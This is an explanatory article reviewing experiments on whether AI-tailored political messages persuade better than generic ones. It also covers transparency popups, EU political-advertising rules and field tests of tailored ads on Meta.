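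### Why didn't the popups help more?

Carrella and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants knew the researchers were using their answers to earlier surveys, which may have bothered them less than secret profiling would. People also tend to accept personalised content more readily than the data collection behind it. And some may have read the popup's statement that the ad suited them as a recommendation.

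The design may also have made the popups look less effective than they were. The researchers told participants that popups would appear on some targeted ads but not all, and in studies 2a and 2b everyone read about microtargeting in the instructions. This may have made participants suspicious of ads without a popup too.

The experiments measured only how persuasive people found the ads. Carrella and colleagues note that a warning might still make people less likely to click on or share an ad, or more likely to support regulation. They plan to test other traits, such as extraversion, and other kinds of ads.

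### Other remedies

A browser extension based on these popups would also raise many false alarms, because an ad can fit a user well without having been targeted at them. Users might then learn to ignore the extension.

Another option is to teach people about their own personality. In a 2021 experiment, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues gave people information about their personality before showing them ads, which made them better at recognising the ads aimed at them. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, that experiment didn't measure whether the ads became less persuasive. The popup studies suggest that someone may recognise that an ad is aimed at them and still like it. Carrella and colleagues propose testing the two methods together.

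Simchon and Lewandowsky are sceptical about regulating what AI systems write. In Scientific American, they argue that people can modify open models to evade the rules, that nobody can agree on what counts as fair output, and that regulating technology companies has become a partisan issue in the United States.

The EU avoids the first two problems by regulating how campaigns use personal data and deliver ads, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its law on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Political ads must carry a label and disclose who paid for them, how much they cost and which audience they target. According to the Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025), online advertisers may use someone's personal data to target political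 ads only with that person's explicit and separate consent. They also may not profile people using sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads in the three months before a vote.

The consent rule is most relevant to Simchon's warning. A campaign that guessed people's openness from their Facebook likes without their consent would break it, even if the ads came from an open model. Pulse-Z reports that the data must also come directly from the person, and that building a legal voter database has become nearly impossible in practice. The ban on foreign sponsors covers advertising, so it would probably do little about trolls who post as ordinary users.

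The labels have the same weakness as the popups, because they rely on people to resist an ad once they know it is targeted. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude from the popup studies that "transparency may not be enough." But transparency can also help people other than the recipient. In October 2026, the Commission launched a pilot of a public repository of online political ads, which will record who paid for each ad and whether the advertiser used personal data to target it. If it includes every version of an ad, journalists and rival parties could catch a party making contradictory promises that a warning to one voter would not reveal.

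The law does not protect voters in the UK, where Simchon's group recruited the participants for its 2024 experiments.

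## Do other experiments find that tailoring by AI adds persuasion?

Simchon's experiments did not include a generic message, but other teams have tested whether tailoring beats one good message written for everyone. They mostly used demographic and political data instead of personality, and found that AI-written messages change people's minds but that tailoring adds little or nothing. Two widely cited experiments provide weaker evidence for tailoring than they first appear to.

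### Evidence for an advantage

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. The messages ranged from shoe ads to appeals for climate action and were tailored to personality, political orientation and moral values, among other things.

In the first study, GPT-3 wrote iPhone ads for people at the high and low ends of four Big Five traits, from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". The researchers showed 120 people both ads in each pair and asked which was more effective, on an 11-point scale running from one ad to the other. People one standard deviation higher in openness leaned 0.36 standard deviations further towards the high-openness ad. The figure was 0.40 for extraversion and 0.29 for conscientiousness, but agreeableness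 had no significant effect. When the researchers repeated the study with 471 people, the effects shrank to 0.16 for openness, 0.29 for extraversion and 0.20 for conscientiousness, and agreeableness again had no significant effect. Telling some participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality did not significantly weaken the effects, which fits what Simchon's group later found with its popups.

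The paper's abstract claims an advantage over "non-personalized messages". But in these two studies, people chose between an ad written for their end of a trait and one written for the opposite end, so there was no generic ad here either. Seeing the two ads together may also make people notice a difference they would miss in ordinary life, where they see one ad at a time.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants defended an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

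GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents without it, raising the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opponent's side by 81.2%. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

The 81.2% figure therefore combines the benefit of tailoring with the benefit of using GPT-4. Tailoring alone raised the odds by 48.7%, based on comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it (1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487). The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the value to p = 0.07 in *Author Correction*, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. They write that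 they cannot conclusively establish that tailoring gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

A 48.7% increase would be large, but the experiment had only 150 debates in each of its four main conditions, too few to show whether the increase was real. A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still mistakenly cited the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

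### Tailored messages against generic ones

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited 8,587 people in the United States. Everyone outside a control group read an argument of about 200 words, written by GPT-4, on one of four political issues. For some participants, GPT-4 tailored the message using one to nine facts about them, such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Others read a generic message, or one tailored to details that were wrong for them.

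The generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points compared with the control group, the tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and tailored messages was not significant on average (p = 0.226), but the generic message did significantly better on two issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader made no clear difference.

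The NATO result shows that whether tailoring appears to help depends on what it is compared with. The generic message moved opinion by 8.37 points, tailored messages by 5.62 and wrongly tailored ones by 0.96. An experiment without the generic message would have found a 4.7-point advantage for tailoring, but a campaign that replaced the generic message with tailored ones would have moved opinion by 2.8 points less.

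Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may depend more on the issue than on the reader. GPT-4 may also misjudge what different groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes that put readers off.

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone ads, argued in a letter to the journal that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, and that the null result was to be expected because the experiment used simple demographics instead of rich psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result does not settle whether AI can improve tailored persuasion, and that the messages showed only marginal evidence of tailoring. But they find the objection to demographics puzzling, since party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns have this information. They add that they measured attitude change in a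 large randomised experiment, unlike the studies by Matz and Simchon.

Finding no benefit from tailoring to demographics can't rule out a benefit from tailoring to personality, but the iPhone studies can't establish one either. For a campaign, the argument about available data is strong because software predicts personality so poorly.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and the other on schoolteachers' political views with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to change people's minds with a generic message, a tailored message, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. All four moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The researchers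 had expected the generic message to do worst and the interview to do best.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-4 had produced different messages. The tailored messages differed from the generic ones in presentation, but their core arguments were largely the same. The experiment therefore mostly tested the effect of presentation, and it provides little evidence about campaigns that give different voters different arguments. It could reliably detect only differences of 2 points or more.

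### The largest test

Detecting a smaller difference takes many more people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after.

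The team tried three kinds of tailoring:

- They put the participant's initial opinion, and the reasons the participant gave for it, into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information along with nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same data to train a second model, which picked the most promising of several possible replies.

Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without it, a relative gain of about 5%. No method in any of the three studies added more than 1 point.

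Other changes made a bigger difference than tailoring. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points to 10.60, or 27%. Prompts based on psychological techniques were less effective, and some, such as reframing an issue in terms of people's moral values, did worse than just asking the model to be persuasive. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%.

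The 51% is a best case, however, while the 0.43 points for tailoring is an average. Training a model to pick persuasive replies added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for commercial ones, which is not much more than tailoring added. The gain from prompting is more relevant to an ordinary campaign, since anyone can ask a model for more facts. But with that prompt, the share of accurate claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%.

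Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the small effect of tailoring to similarities in how people respond to political messages. If message A moves everyone by 8 points and message B by 6, a campaign should send everyone message A, however much it knows about them. Tailoring helps only if some people respond better to B, and the results suggest that such differences are small.

A second set of experiments, published the same week, found a similar result. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video ads typically do. According to a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website, the researchers also separated the effects of facts and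 personalisation, and found that facts were central to persuasion and personalisation was largely unnecessary.

### Why do the answers differ?

| Experiment | Tailored to | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT ads | Openness | Version for the opposite end of the trait | Ratings of the ad | Small advantage |
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone ads | Four personality traits | Version for the opposite end of the trait | Preference between two ads | Advantage for three traits |
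| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and party | GPT-4 without the data | Attitude change after a debate | Possible advantage, not significant |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic message | Attitudes after one message | No advantage |
| Argyle and colleagues | Information from a survey | Generic message | Attitude change after one message | No clear advantage |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons, demographics and politics | Same approach without the data | Attitude change after a conversation | 0.43 points |

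The choice of comparison probably explains much of the disagreement. Only the two experiments without a generic message found a clear advantage for tailoring to personality, and later researchers sometimes overlook that this comparison was missing. For example, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes Simchon's ads as more persuasive than "non-personalized ads", repeating the wording of his abstract.

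The same two experiments also asked people what they thought of the ads, while the other four measured their views on an issue. These two kinds of measure can give different results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's personality and emotional language while it asked people to give to charity. This changed how much people trusted and empathised with the chatbot, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

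Sample size accounts for some of the remaining differences. Based on the published p-value, Hackenburg and Margetts's result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. That range includes the 0.43-point gain in the largest study, and Argyle's experiments would probably have missed a gain that small too. So these null results don't contradict the largest study.

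Knowing someone's age or party beforehand may also help a model less in a conversation, where it can respond to their objections as they raise them. A Facebook ad can't do this, but Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no advantage from tailoring there either.

It is still unclear whether targeting by personality works better than targeting by demographics, because none of the experiments in the table combines personality targeting, a generic message and a measure of attitude change. The closest later study to Simchon's is *AI meets politics* (2026), which examines AI-generated messages targeted by political orientation, age and personality in 15 countries. Longer conversations have been studied even less, and *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment* notes a lack of studies on how a model's personality affects persuasion over several turns.

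Some evidence suggests that targeting can beat the best generic message when a campaign doesn't rely on AI to guess what people want. In a 2023 study described by MIT News, targeting ads by one attribute, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Adding more attributes brought no further benefit. The researchers chose the message for each group by testing existing messages on people. Hackenburg and Margetts point out that the advantage also depended on the issue. A campaign might gain more from testing several ads on voters than from asking a language model to guess what a 45-year-old Republican would like to hear.

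### What happens in real campaigns?

Outside an experiment, a campaign has to compete for attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because long, fact-filled conversations were the most persuasive, and it is unclear whether people would choose to have them outside a survey. Participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

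In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested AI-tailored ads under more realistic conditions by paying to run them on Meta's platforms in the UK. The ads promoted a travel article, not a political cause, and targeted women, men, people aged 18–24 and people aged 55 or over. For each group, the researchers ran a generic ad, three tailored ads and a picture with no text, then counted interactions such as likes, comments and shares.

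Overall, tailoring did not significantly increase engagement, but the raw figures vary a lot between groups. When the AI adapted its tone and language to the audience, 27% of women engaged with the ad, compared with 21% for the generic version. Among young adults the figures were 26% and 20%, but among older adults the tailored ad did worse, at 14% against 19%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain all of these gaps, but the wording may not explain them either, because Meta's software chose which users saw each ad. The picture without text did as well as many of the written ads, which suggests that engagement is a crude measure of the text's effect.

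The team also asked 800 people to choose between the same ads in a survey. Men, women and young adults preferred the generic ad, although it had no significant advantage on Meta. This is another reason not to use Simchon's ratings to predict how people would react to an ad in their feed.

Wording did affect who saw the ads. When the researchers let Meta choose the audience, 63% of those shown the picture without text were male. Adding text in a style aimed at women reduced this to 54%, but adding text in a style aimed at older people cut their share of the audience from 14% to 8%. A campaign could therefore tailor an ad well and still have the platform show it mostly to people outside the intended audience.

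*Who Do Parties Target?* covers 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections between 2020 and 2022, and describes targeting as a near-universal feature of digital campaigns. Those elections came before campaigns had ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show whether tailoring by AI makes ads more persuasive.

According to *Preaching to the choirs* (2026), research suggests that parties use microtargeting to mobilise their existing voters rather than to win new ones, though most of these studies come from the United States. A tailored ad could help mobilise supporters even if it changes nobody's opinion. Testing this would require sending tailored and generic ads to comparable groups of supporters during a real election and comparing their turnout, which none of the AI tailoring experiments described here did.
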